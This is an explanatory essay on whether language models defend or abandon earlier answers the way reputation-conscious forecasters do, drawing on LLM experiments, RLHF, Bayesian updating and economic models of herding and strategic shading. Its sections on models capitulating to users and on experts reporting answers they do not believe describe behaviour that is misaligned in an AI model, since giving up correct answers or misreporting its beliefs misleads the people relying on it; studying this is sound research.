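# Do language models defend their earlier answers the way reputation-conscious forecasters do?

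## How an answer is revised and who judges it

Users of conversational language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often object to an answer or ask whether the model is sure. The model then either repeats its answer or changes it, sometimes repeating a mistake or giving up a correct answer. Economists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1980s. A professional forecaster who has published a forecast must decide how far to revise it when new evidence comes in. Clients and employers see the revision, so looking skilled can matter to the forecaster as well as being right. People also judge language models' answers, and developers use those judgments to train the models.

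Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models about the latitudes of cities. In one sample exchange, the model chooses between two latitudes for Ban Pa Sak, 16.8 and 25.3 degrees, and picks 25.3. The experimenters then tell it that a second language model, which gets 70% of such questions right, picked 16.8, and that it may change its answer. There is no second model; the experimenters made up its answer and its accuracy. The true latitude is 16.8, so switching would correct the model's answer. If the model had started with 16.8 and the advice had been 25.3, switching would have produced an error.

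That leaves four outcomes to keep apart. The model can hold a right answer, hold a wrong one, drop a right one or drop a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the transitions for openly available models that had to reconsider their answers without any new evidence. Here are two of the results, both for models from Meta's Llama family:

| First answer, then second | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic |
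|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 2,762 | 186 |
| Right, then wrong | 159 | 44 |
| Wrong, then right | 122 | 381 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 227 | 708 |

Reconsidering raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and lowered the larger model's by 1.1, even though the smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones and the larger model only 5%. Both corrected about 35% of their wrong answers. The results differed mostly because the smaller model started with only 17% of the arithmetic right, so it had few right answers to lose, while the larger model started with 89% of the reading questions right.

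Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, turns this into a break-even rule. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model drops, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

and reconsidering helps only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For the larger Llama model the threshold comes to about 87%, just under its starting accuracy. Someone who knew only how often each model changed its answers could not have worked out which of them gained.

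Those 44 spoiled arithmetic answers are 3% of all the questions but 19% of the ones the model first got right, and *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) warns that the two rates measure different things. A model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), one way of asking for clarification led a model to do this with 79% of its wrong answers to answerable questions.

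### When a revision is justified

The outcome alone can't show whether a revision was reasonable, because good evidence sometimes leads a careful reasoner to drop a correct answer. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives how confident one should be after new evidence, based on one's earlier confidence and how likely the evidence would be if each answer were true.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The model's confidence in A, meaning the probability it assigns to A being correct, is 0.80. An adviser who is right 70% of the time says B. If A is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If B is correct, the adviser has got it right, which happens 70% of the time. So

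P(A, given that the adviser says B) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The model's confidence in A should fall a good deal, but its answer should stay A. Only an adviser with an accuracy above 80% would justify a switch. A model that starts with a confidence of 0.60 should switch when the 70% adviser disagrees, because its confidence in A falls to 0.39. *Persistence* means keeping an earlier answer more often than the evidence warrants, and *capitulation* means dropping one under challenge more often than it warrants. Both terms describe departures from this standard, so keeping or changing an answer is not enough for either to apply.

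The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Kumaran and colleagues used the stated accuracy this way for their ideal reasoner, although they also told the model that the adviser had been trained on the same data. Two systems with the same training data probably share some mistakes. Suppose both are wrong on 12% of questions, rather than the 6% expected under independence. The adviser's disagreement should then lower the model's confidence only to 0.69. It may therefore be reasonable for a model to lower its confidence less than the simple formula prescribes.

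A bare "Are you sure?" is harder to weigh as evidence. It should lower the model's confidence only if users question wrong answers more often than right ones. If they do so twice as often, a confidence of 0.80 should fall to 0.67. The question can also prompt the model to reason again and find a mistake. Bayes' rule doesn't account for this, because it assumes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know.

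Good revisions also have to be unpredictable. In the example, the adviser has a 38% chance of saying B, which would lower confidence in A to 0.63, and a 62% chance of saying A, which would raise it to about 0.90. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 0.80, the same as the starting confidence. For any Bayesian reasoner and any evidence, the average revised confidence equals the starting confidence. If a forecaster can tell today that next month's forecast will be higher, today's forecast is too low.

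Statisticians call this the martingale property, and it can be tested without knowing the right answers. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, regress the change in a model's confidence on its initial confidence across many questions. A Bayesian's slope is zero on average. A positive slope means that high confidence tends to rise and low confidence tends to fall, so the model is moving further in the direction of its first opinion. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied a related test to forecasts of the economy and of energy use. Each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions, but the correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests.

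Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, give a test for the opposite fault, moving too much. They show that a Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls, where movement is the squared change in a probability *p* and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). In the adviser example, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.017. A model that drops from 0.80 to 0.20 when a user objects and returns to 0.80 when the user relents has moved by a total of 0.72 without becoming more certain. One such episode could be chance, but a repeated pattern would show that the model moves too much.

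A model that never changes its confidence passes both tests, though, because a revision of zero has no predictable direction and is never excessive. To detect this stubbornness, researchers need to know how strong the evidence was, which is why experiments that state an adviser's accuracy are useful.

### What the model receives and how developers train it

A language model receives its earlier answer as text in the input, whereas a person remembers giving one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes an interface that doesn't store the conversation between requests, so the developer sends all of it each time. A trial feature does store the conversation on Anthropic's servers for a short time. According to the guide, earlier replies under the model's name need not have come from the model.

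Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training language models, gives an example in which a user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting, the model replies that six would be fine, and the user asks if it is sure. Software joins these messages into one sequence, with markers to show who wrote what, and the model continues it. An experimenter can therefore delete or replace the model's first answer and see how the second changes, which nobody can do with a human forecaster.

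A *base model*, the product of the first stage of training, has learned only to predict text. Lambert notes that it may follow a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. Base models can already respond to evidence in a fairly orderly way. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) found that the larger and more capable ones follow Bayes' rule more closely. *Instruction tuning* then trains the model on examples of requests with suitable replies, until it answers questions instead of continuing them.

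Next comes *approval training*, which the field calls reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Asking a person about every answer would take far too long, so developers train a second system, the *reward model*, to stand in for the raters. It gives each answer a score, and developers fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

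1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

This procedure doesn't require the preferred answer to be true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong. In a long conversation, raters usually judge just the last reply. If that reply responds to a challenge, raters can also see the earlier answer and the user's objection, and either could sway them. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. In this kind of training, which has grown quickly since 2024, the reward depends on the answer being correct.

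### The forecaster's position

In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) model how human forecasters behave. Forecasters share some public information, which yields a consensus. Each also has a private signal, such as a reading of the data that nobody else has made. The honest forecast is an average of the consensus and the private signal, weighted by their precision. If the consensus for economic growth is 2%, a forecaster's private signal points to 4%, and the consensus is three times as precise as the signal, the honest forecast is 2.5%.

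The evaluator, who might be a client, an employer or the market, wants to know how good the forecaster's private information is. Anyone who knows the consensus and the weights can work backwards from the forecast of 2.5% to the signal of 4%, then compare that signal with actual growth. The forecaster is therefore graded on the signal rather than the forecast. As a result, reporting honestly and looking skilled can call for different forecasts, and models of herding are built on this difference. Sometimes the evaluator has to judge before the outcome is known, or never learns it. The reports are then the only evidence of skill, and in signalling models a forecaster may stay consistent to look well informed.

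The parts of this story have rough counterparts in a language model. Private information corresponds to what the model learned in training and can work out for itself, and the consensus corresponds to the user's opinion or the common view of a question. The evaluator corresponds to a rater or a reward model, with access to the correct answer when a program can check it, but often not otherwise. A forecaster anticipates the evaluator's verdict and may have a *reputational concern*, an interest in being thought skilled apart from any interest in being right. A deployed model, however, answers after such verdicts have shaped it, and it is an open question whether they left anything that works like a reputational concern.

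### One's own past and other people's answers

Persistence and capitulation describe how a new answer relates to one's own earlier answer, while herding and anti-herding describe how it relates to other people's answers. *Herding* means reporting a forecast closer to the consensus than one's own information justifies, and *anti-herding* means reporting one further away. The two kinds of distortion are easy to confuse because a single number can show both.

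Suppose the consensus for growth stays at 2%, and after some news a forecaster's honest estimate is 3%. If the forecaster had earlier said 4% and now says 3.6%, the new figure is too close to the old one and too far from the consensus. A researcher who looked only at the consensus would record anti-herding. If the forecaster had instead moved from 2.2% to 2.6%, the same reluctance to revise would leave the forecast too close to the consensus, and the researcher would record herding. To identify the cause, the researcher needs the forecaster's previous figure, other people's figures and some estimate of what an honest forecast would have been.

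Abandoning an answer and adopting someone else's are even harder to tell apart in conversations with a model, because a model that switches from A to the user's B does both at once. Kumaran and colleagues separate the two by replacing one answer at a time with "xx". In some trials the prompt shows the adviser's answer but hides the model's own, so the model has no visible past answer to defend. In others it shows the model's answer but hides the adviser's, so the model has no other answer to adopt.

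## Why experts repeat themselves when their skill is being judged

A well-informed person has less reason to change an answer than someone who is guessing, so if both estimate the same quantity twice, the well-informed person's estimates will usually be closer together. An observer who can't check their accuracy may therefore treat consistency as evidence of skill. Economists call an action a *signal* of a hidden quality when people with that quality are more likely to take it. If consistency signals skill, a less skilled person can gain by repeating an answer they no longer believe.

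People also stick to answers for reasons that don't depend on being observed, which *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) distinguishes from the wish to look skilled. One is anchoring, in which a number sways people because they have just considered it. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1974 by generating a random number and asking people whether the United Nations had more African members than that. The number influenced their later estimates, although it told them nothing. Another is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, which a person can avoid by not changing their mind. Repeating an answer also saves the effort of thinking again. These effects should all be equally strong whether or not anyone is judging the answers. If people persist in order to look skilled, they should persist more when an observer rewards apparent skill.

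### What repeating an answer gains and costs

In Falk and Zimmermann's model, a person answers the same question twice in front of an observer, choosing Red or Blue each time. The right answer stays the same. A share α of people are skilled and know the right answer. The others are unskilled and get a private clue before each answer. The first clue is correct with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂, which is at least as high. People know whether they are skilled, but the observer knows only α and doesn't learn the right answer.

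An expert gains 1 for a right answer and loses β times the probability that the observer gives to the expert being unskilled. So β measures how much reputation matters. It is the number of right answers needed to make up for the observer going from certain that the expert is skilled to certain that the expert is unskilled.

Suppose an unskilled person has said Red and then gets a clue that points to Blue. Let *l* be the probability that Red is right, given both clues. By Bayes' rule,

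*l* = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂].

This is never above one half, because the second clue is at least as good as the first. Suppose also that the observer expects everyone to repeat their answer and would take a change as proof that the person is unskilled. Repeating Red is then worth *l* − β(1 − α), since the observer learns nothing from it and goes on thinking the person unskilled with probability 1 − α. Switching to Blue is worth (1 − *l*) − β. Repeating is at least as good if

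αβ ≥ 1 − 2*l*.

The left side is the reputation that the person keeps by repeating, and the right side is the accuracy they give up.

If the first clue is right 60% of the time, the second is right 70% of the time, and they disagree, then *l* is 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39. Repeating the first answer would be right 39% of the time and switching 61%, so a person will repeat it only if αβ is at least about 0.22. If half of all people are skilled, β need only be 0.43, so a person would repeat the first answer even if their whole reputation were worth less than half as much as a right answer. If one person in ten is skilled, β must be about 2.2. A more accurate second clue raises the threshold for αβ, which reaches 0.71 when that clue is right 90% of the time.

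When the condition holds, the model has an equilibrium in which everyone repeats, meaning that nobody gains by doing anything else and people behave as the observer expects. Unskilled people are then right 60% of the time, when they could have been right 70% of the time. Repeating doesn't make them look more skilled, because everyone does it and the observer still puts their chance of being skilled at α. They repeat only to avoid what the observer would think if they switched. Falk and Zimmermann have to assume what that would be, since nobody switches in this equilibrium. They argue that the worst interpretation, that the person is unskilled, is plausible because a skilled person would have the most to lose by switching. If reputation matters little enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows the evidence.

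The result depends on skilled people knowing the answer from the start, so that only unskilled people have a reason to change theirs. It also depends on the right answer staying the same. When everyone knows that circumstances have changed, repeating an old answer can look rigid or even stupid. Falk and Zimmermann suggest that this is why politicians who reverse a position work so hard to explain what has changed.

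People can also be their own observers, which economists call *self-signalling*. They remember what they did better than what they knew when they did it, so they may later judge their own ability by whether they were consistent. Someone could then stick to an earlier judgment even when nobody else is watching. This makes the theory more general but also harder to refute, because removing the audience from an experiment no longer removes every observer.

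### Counting letters for an employer

Falk and Zimmermann tested the role of the audience with students at the University of Bonn. The students looked at a text of 1,966 letters for a minute and estimated how many e's it contained, then did the same with a second text. They knew that both texts contained the same number of e's (233), but not what the number was. Each estimate earned up to five euros, depending on its accuracy. Most of those who described their method had counted the e's in a few rows and multiplied by the number of rows.

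Sixty-four of the students also had an employer to impress. The employers were 32 other participants, who each chose one of two students for a third task, counting the letter "a", and earned more if that student did well. The chosen student received a ten-euro prize and could earn more from the task. The employers saw only the gap between each student's two answers. Another 72 students made the two estimates with no employer.

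| | With an employer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between the two estimates | 17.3 | 53.8 |
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Share of gaps above 30 | under 15% | over 40% |
| Correlation between a person's gap and their total error | not significant | 0.43 |

The estimators were right to expect employers to value consistency. Three quarters of the employers chose the estimator whose answers differed less. An estimator whose answers differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of getting the job, compared with about 22% for one whose answers differed by more than 31.

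Among students without an employer, those with a smaller gap between their two answers tended to be more skilled, as the last row shows. Among students with an employer, this correlation was no longer detectable. Less able estimators could give two similar answers as easily as anyone else, so employers' preference for consistency had made it nearly useless as a sign of skill. The evidence for this last claim is weaker than the rest, because most gaps were small once employers rewarded consistency, and with so little variation among 64 people, a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed.

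Anchoring, cognitive dissonance and the effort of thinking can't easily explain why the two groups differed, because both gave a first estimate and earned the same for accuracy. Only the group with an employer stood to gain by looking skilled.

It is less clear that the employers made people too consistent. Because the two texts had the same number of e's, the first count was useful evidence for the second estimate. A person who gave both counts equal weight would move their estimate only half as far as one who reported the second count alone. If the students without an employer reported the second count alone, their ideal gap would have been about 27. This rough comparison suggests that the employers moved people from too little consistency to slightly too much. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, a later account of this work, also concludes that others value consistency and that people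 respond by acting consistently.

### Estimating peas, before and after advice

The next experiment gives clearer evidence of persistence. Falk and Zimmermann showed 54 students a bowl of 3,000 peas and paid them up to ten euros for estimating the number accurately. Twenty-eight of the students wrote down an estimate, which an experimenter recorded. They then learned that an earlier group, also paid for accuracy, had given an average estimate of 2,615, and that such averages are often close to the truth. After that, they could revise their estimates. The other 26 students looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing down until they had the same information.

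The advice of 2,615 was good, since only five of the 28 first estimates were closer to the true number, 3,000. About 28% of the final estimates in this group were within 300 of the advice, compared with 54% in the group that had not committed to a number. Many students hardly moved from their first figure. On average, the committed group's final estimates were 464 further from the advice and 512 further from the truth than the other group's. These averages are imprecise because the samples are small and the estimates ranged from 500 to 5,800. In a rank-based test, the difference in distance from the advice is just short of significant at the 5% level, while the difference in accuracy is significant.

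Falk and Zimmermann rule out the possibility that students who had to write down a first estimate looked harder and so had better reason to trust it, because greater effort should have made their final estimates more accurate, not less. Their case against the other explanations is less convincing here than in the letter-counting task. They argue that both groups formed a belief about the number, so dissonance and the effort of thinking should have affected both equally. But a student who has already written down a number can keep it without effort, while one who hasn't still has to produce one. Writing a number down may also make it a stronger anchor. The experimenter knew the first estimate, but nobody offered a reward for looking skilled.

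The same economists later favored a different explanation, an internal desire to act consistently. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) again found that people who write down a first estimate end up with less accurate beliefs, and concluded that this desire explains the result well. Other psychological research also suggests that a first opinion can get in the way of advice without any concern for reputation. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) argue that people who already hold an opinion give too little weight to other people's, and so gain less from advice than they could. Kumaran and colleagues make much the same comparison as the peas task when they hide a language model's first answer from it. This comparison can show that a visible earlier answer matters, but not that a concern for reputation is the reason.

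Two further studies by Falk and Zimmermann show how much an early statement can affect later behavior. In one, 32 students said in a questionnaire how much of 15 euros they would give to charity if someone asked them. The average was 4.27 euros. When the experimenters later gave them 15 euros and asked for a donation, they gave 5.38 euros on average, and almost two thirds gave exactly what they had said. Another 32 students, who had not answered the hypothetical question, gave 7.63 euros on average.

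In the other study, 44 of 48 students agreed that a murderer they had read about should stay in prison for life. Only 32 of 47 agreed when they had first considered the statement that everyone, even a dangerous criminal, deserves a second chance. That statement may have made them feel bound to be consistent, but it may also have reminded them of an argument for mercy. Neither study involved a test of skill.

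In the reputational model, unlike in most psychological explanations, people understand the new evidence correctly and then give an answer they don't believe. But people can also misread the evidence. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, a review of research on such misreading, describes how people who want their beliefs to fit together interpret new information as more favorable to their existing view than it is. Paying them to be accurate made the distortion worse, apparently because the prospect of money put them in a good mood. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, by contrast, a larger reward for accuracy makes people more willing to switch. Raising the reward is therefore one way to find out whether people who stick to an answer are misreading the evidence or hiding what they believe.

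### When the evaluator learns who was right

*Persistence and Snap Decision Making* (Tajika, 2017) shows that experts may repeat an earlier recommendation even when the evaluator eventually learns what happened, as forecasters' clients usually do. In this model, even able experts can be wrong, and the evaluator sees both the recommendations and the truth before judging the expert. The second clue is always better than the first, but perhaps only slightly. If it raises the odds of being right by 20%, then the second clue is right only about 55% of the time when the two conflict, so the expert loses little accuracy by ignoring it.

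Experts who repeat themselves may gain a record of having been right twice. Tajika gives an example in which 40% of experts are only guessing at first, 20% are right three times in four, and 40% are always right. Suppose the second clue is no better than the first and the evaluator expects honest reports. From Tajika's formulas, the evaluator would put an expert's ability, meaning the chance that their first clue is right, at 0.87 after two correct reports, 0.57 after one and 0.53 after none. Because being wrong twice is hardly worse than being wrong once, and being right twice is much better, an expert with conflicting clues has good reason to repeat the first report and hope it was right. In the example, a correct final recommendation also earns 1.2 on the same scale. Even so, experts repeat themselves in equilibrium, and honest reporting isn't an equilibrium, unless the second clue raises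 the odds by more than about 20%.

The small improvement in the evidence causes this result. It holds even if the experts don't know how able they are, because the second clue improves everyone's odds in the same proportion and a conflict between the two clues leaves all of them equally unsure.

Tajika then lets the expert stay silent until the second clue arrives, which would hide any conflict between the clues. There is still an equilibrium in which experts speak early and then stick to what they said. The evaluator expects more of an answer based on better evidence, so a success is less impressive and a mistake counts more heavily against the expert. By committing early, experts make sure they are judged on their weaker evidence. Tajika compares this to self-handicapping, in which people perform below their best to protect their self-esteem.

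### Bold at first, rigid later

With more than two reports, the same expert can revise too much at one time and too little at another. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) studies a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. The manager at first exaggerates what new information shows, but eventually becomes too reluctant to act on it. According to the survey *Learning from Experts* (2008), managers in this model know their own ability, and the able ones observe the true state of things more precisely. They care about the project's revenue and about their reputation at the end of each period. The market can't see their information, so it judges how good that information is by how much their investments change.

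A small calculation shows why the same change can look good early and bad later. Suppose that two honest forecasters are learning about a fixed quantity, which has a variance of 1 before either has any information. The able forecaster's observations have an error variance of 1 and the other's have an error variance of 4. By Bayes' rule, the average squared size of their revisions is:

| Observation | Able forecaster | Less able forecaster |
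|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.07 |

An able forecaster makes larger revisions at first than a less able one because the able forecaster's observations deserve more weight. By the third observation, the able forecaster already knows most of what there is to know, while the less able one still has more to learn. A forecaster who wants to look able therefore has reason to make large changes early and small ones later.

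Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, points out that managers benefit from exaggerating at the start only because they have no reputation tied up in the starting point. A first move departs from what everyone believed, while a later one suggests that the manager's own earlier choice was a mistake. Prendergast and Stole's result depends on a market that judges managers by the size of their changes as they learn, but it doesn't require rewards that rise especially steeply for the very best managers. So neither over-reaction in a forecaster's first few revisions nor under-reaction later rules out a reputational concern.

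### When changing one's mind looks good

Li reaches a more surprising result by supposing that able experts learn faster as well as knowing more. An able expert's first clue is right with probability *p*₀ and the second with probability *p*₁. A mediocre expert's first clue is no better than a coin toss, and the second is right with probability *r*. Able experts improve faster if

(1 − *r*)/*r* ≥ *p*₀(1 − *p*₁) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₀)].

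The left side gives a mediocre expert's odds that the second clue is wrong when the two clues conflict, and the right side gives an able expert's. If *p*₀ is 0.70, *p*₁ is 0.95 and *r* is 0.70, an able expert can be 89% sure of the second clue after a conflict, and a mediocre one only 70% sure.

As in Tajika's model, the evaluator eventually learns the truth. From best to worst, the possible records are being right twice, changing to the right answer, changing to the wrong one, and being wrong twice. An expert who repeats an answer will therefore get either the best record or the worst. An able expert with conflicting clues has only an 11% chance of being right twice by repeating the first answer, so switching is the better choice. A mediocre expert has a 30% chance and may risk repeating it. In equilibrium, if able experts' first clues are good enough, able experts follow the new evidence,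 while mediocre ones sometimes stand by an answer they think is wrong.

A change of mind can then be a sign of ability even before anyone knows the truth. With these numbers, an able expert's clues conflict 32% of the time, and the expert always switches when they do. A mediocre expert's clues conflict half the time, but if mediocre experts repeat themselves in more than 36% of those cases, they switch less often than able ones. Whether they persist that much depends on how the market pays. If pay rises in proportion to reputation, they persist less than this, and consistency remains the better sign. If top reputations earn disproportionately more, the gamble of persisting becomes more attractive, and a change of mind can become the better sign. Li expects this where mistakes are very damaging, as in starting a war or forecasting a financial crisis, and expects consistency to be more valued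 in routine work such as forecasting demand for an existing product.

A few able experts can be enough to make the others repeat their first reports. In another of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is able. An able expert's first clue is right 95% of the time, and the second is always right. A mediocre expert's first clue is useless, and the second is right 90% of the time. When the two clues conflict, mediocre experts still repeat the first about half the time, so their final reports are right only about 70% of the time overall.

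Li's favorable view of mind changes assumes that able experts improve faster than mediocre ones and that experts know how able they are. If mediocre experts improve faster and an able expert's first clue is good enough, both able and mediocre experts repeat themselves, and the evaluator learns nothing from the second report. If experts don't know their own ability, consistency always looks better, because able and mediocre experts respond to conflicting clues in much the same way.

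*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) extends Li's model to two experts, one of whom may see the other's first report before revising. As in Li's model, the less able expert is the one who may persist, and a colleague's agreement can make this more likely. Some of the added reluctance to switch is justified, because the agreement is evidence that the first answer is right. In the earlier example, an unskilled person's first clue is right 60% of the time, the second is right 70% of the time, and the two conflict. Suppose a colleague whose own first clue is also right 60% of the time privately agrees with the first answer. The chance that this answer is right rises from 39% to 49%. Switching is still slightly more accurate, but under Falk and Zimmermann's condition, αβ now needs to reach only about 0.02, instead of 0.22, for the person to persist.

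## Herding and anti-herding in theory

Even a forecaster with no earlier answer to defend may have reason to misreport, because everyone already has some idea of what to expect. Let μ be this consensus and *s* the forecaster's private signal. Marinovic and colleagues study forecasts of the form

*f* = μ + α(*s* − μ),

where α is the weight on the signal. If ν is the precision of the consensus and τ the precision of the signal (precision is one divided by the variance of the error), the honest weight is τ/(τ + ν). A smaller weight is herding and a larger one is anti-herding. In the earlier growth example, where the consensus was 2% and the honest forecast 2.5%, the honest weight is a quarter. A forecaster who says 2.2% is herding, and one who says 3% is anti-herding.

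### Agreement without herding

Forecasters may agree because they have the same information. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding". When interest rates suddenly rise, for example, many investors sell shares at the same time, even if none of them copied the others.

Honest forecasts also cluster when private information is poor. Suppose growth varies around the consensus with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If private signals are as precise as the consensus, honest forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.50 points around their average. If the signals are only a tenth as precise, the forecasts' standard deviation falls to 0.29 points, because everyone relies more on the consensus. As Marinovic and colleagues point out, a narrow range of forecasts therefore does not prove herding.

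People may also copy each other honestly. In an *information cascade*, investors decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Once the investors who have bought outnumber those who have declined by two, every later investor should buy regardless of their own signal. If each signal is right 55% of the time, Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that the cascade settles on the wrong choice 43% of the time, compared with 45% for an investor acting alone. A hundred investors who agree may therefore be hardly more reliable than one. Bikhchandani and Sharma count this as herding because the copying is deliberate. It isn't herding by the definition used here, since everyone acts on the best estimate they can make from their own signal and other people's choices.

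### Being wrong in company

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that managers may ignore their own good information and copy other managers to protect their reputations. In the paper's model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either able or not, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. Able managers tend to receive the same signal, while the others receive noise, so a disagreement suggests that at least one manager isn't able.

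Suppose half of all managers are able, an able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and any two able managers receive the same signal. The investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. If the employer believes that both managers followed their signals, and later learns the outcome, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the second manager is able:

| Second manager's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
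|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Different from the first manager's | 0.53 | 0.13 |

A mistake does much less damage to a manager's reputation if the other manager made it too. When the second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's decision, either choice is equally likely to be right. Copying the first manager then gives the second an average reputation of about 0.56, compared with 0.33 for following the signal.

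In equilibrium the second manager always copies the first, so an employer who understands this learns nothing from their agreement, and the second manager's reputation stays at 0.50. If many managers decide in turn, they all copy the first. In this example they are right 65% of the time, the same as the first manager alone, although pooling all their signals would raise this to almost 80%.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to receive similar signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their article, show that it usually doesn't. Suppose the signals are independent and 60% of investments succeed. The first manager invests, which reveals a good signal, and the second manager has an equally reliable bad one. The two signals cancel out, so the chance of success is 60% again, and a second manager who wants to be right will also invest. But if success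 earns 1 and failure loses 2, the investment loses 0.2 on average, and an owner who knew both signals would turn it down.

Herding can break down when managers know something about their own ability. In the example with the table, a manager who has private reasons to put their own chance of being able above two thirds, rather than at one half, can risk disagreeing openly. Some managers with less reason for confidence then contradict the first manager just to look confident, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

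### Why an honest forecast can look unskilled

A forecaster can also herd without another forecaster to copy. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) describes a forecaster who doesn't know their own ability and cares only about seeming well informed. An evaluator sees the forecast, later learns the outcome, and uses both to judge how precise the forecaster's signals are. Economists call this *reputational cheap talk*, "cheap" because no message is harder to send than another.

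Suppose the consensus is 0, the forecaster's signal is 2, and both have a precision of 1. The honest forecast is 1. An evaluator who believes that forecasts are honest will double this to recover the signal of 2, then compare the signal with the outcome. But the forecaster expects the outcome to be about 1, so a signal of 2 will probably look inaccurate. It would be better if the evaluator thought the signal had been 1, and a report of 0.5 achieves this. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives the same answer:

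report = [τ/(τ + ν)]² *s* + (1 − [τ/(τ + ν)]²) μ = ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0 = 0.5.

The forecaster applies the honest weight of one half twice, first to turn the signal into an estimate and again because the evaluator will undo the weighting once.

For any report *m*, the evaluator infers a signal of 2*m*. The expected squared gap between that signal and the outcome is 0.5 + (2*m* − 1)², which is 1.5 for the honest report and 0.5 for the shaded one. Shading therefore makes the forecaster look more skilled, even though it raises the forecast's expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.75.

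This works only because the forecaster has both public and private information. If there were no consensus, or if the signal were perfect, the honest estimate would equal the signal and the forecaster would have no reason to misreport it.

### When the evaluator expects shading

An evaluator who has noticed the shading will multiply reports by four instead of two. A report of 0.5 then reveals the signal of 2 again, so the forecaster would rather report 0.25. If the evaluator starts multiplying by eight, the forecaster would rather report 0.125. This can go on forever, because as long as the evaluator can work out the exact signal from the report, a forecaster with a signal of 2 will want to report what someone with a signal of 1 would say.

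The forecaster can still credibly reveal whether the signal is above or below the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an equilibrium with two messages, "high" and "low". A signal of 2 means a 92% chance that the outcome will be above 0, and a signal of 0.3 means a 58% chance. A forecaster with either signal does best to say "high", because if the outcome is above 0, the evaluator will think better of someone who said "high". The evaluator would not believe a more exact claim in either case.

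When forecasters say "high", the outcome averages √(1/π), or about 0.56, so a rational evaluator reads the message as a forecast of 0.56. This is below the honest estimate of a forecaster with a signal of 2 and above that of one with a signal of 0.3, but it is right on average. Reports in this equilibrium are therefore coarse but not shaded, and a test of whether the forecasts predict their own errors would detect no bias. Their expected squared error is still 0.68, compared with 0.50 for honest forecasts and 1 for always repeating the consensus.

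This result assumes a fully rational evaluator and a forecaster who cares only about reputation. Some shading can remain if the evaluator is naive or the forecaster also cares about accuracy. There is also always an equilibrium in which the evaluator ignores the forecasts and the forecaster has no reason to make them informative.

In a companion article, *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in almost every model where signals vary continuously, experts can't fully reveal their information. With only two possible outcomes and two possible signals, honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the outcome is uncertain enough. If experts' signals are right 65% of the time on average, for example, it is an equilibrium when the initial probability of each outcome is between 35% and 65%. Outside that range, an expert whose signal points to the initially less likely outcome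 still thinks the other outcome is more probable, and so prefers to report the other one.

### Competing for a single prize

Forecasters also compete in contests. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, used to write about the most accurate forecaster in its contest. Ottaviani and Sørensen model a contest with a very large number of forecasters, in which those closest to the outcome share the prize. The expected payoff from a forecast is the chance that it is right divided by the number of rivals who would also be right, so forecasters gain more from being right when few others are.

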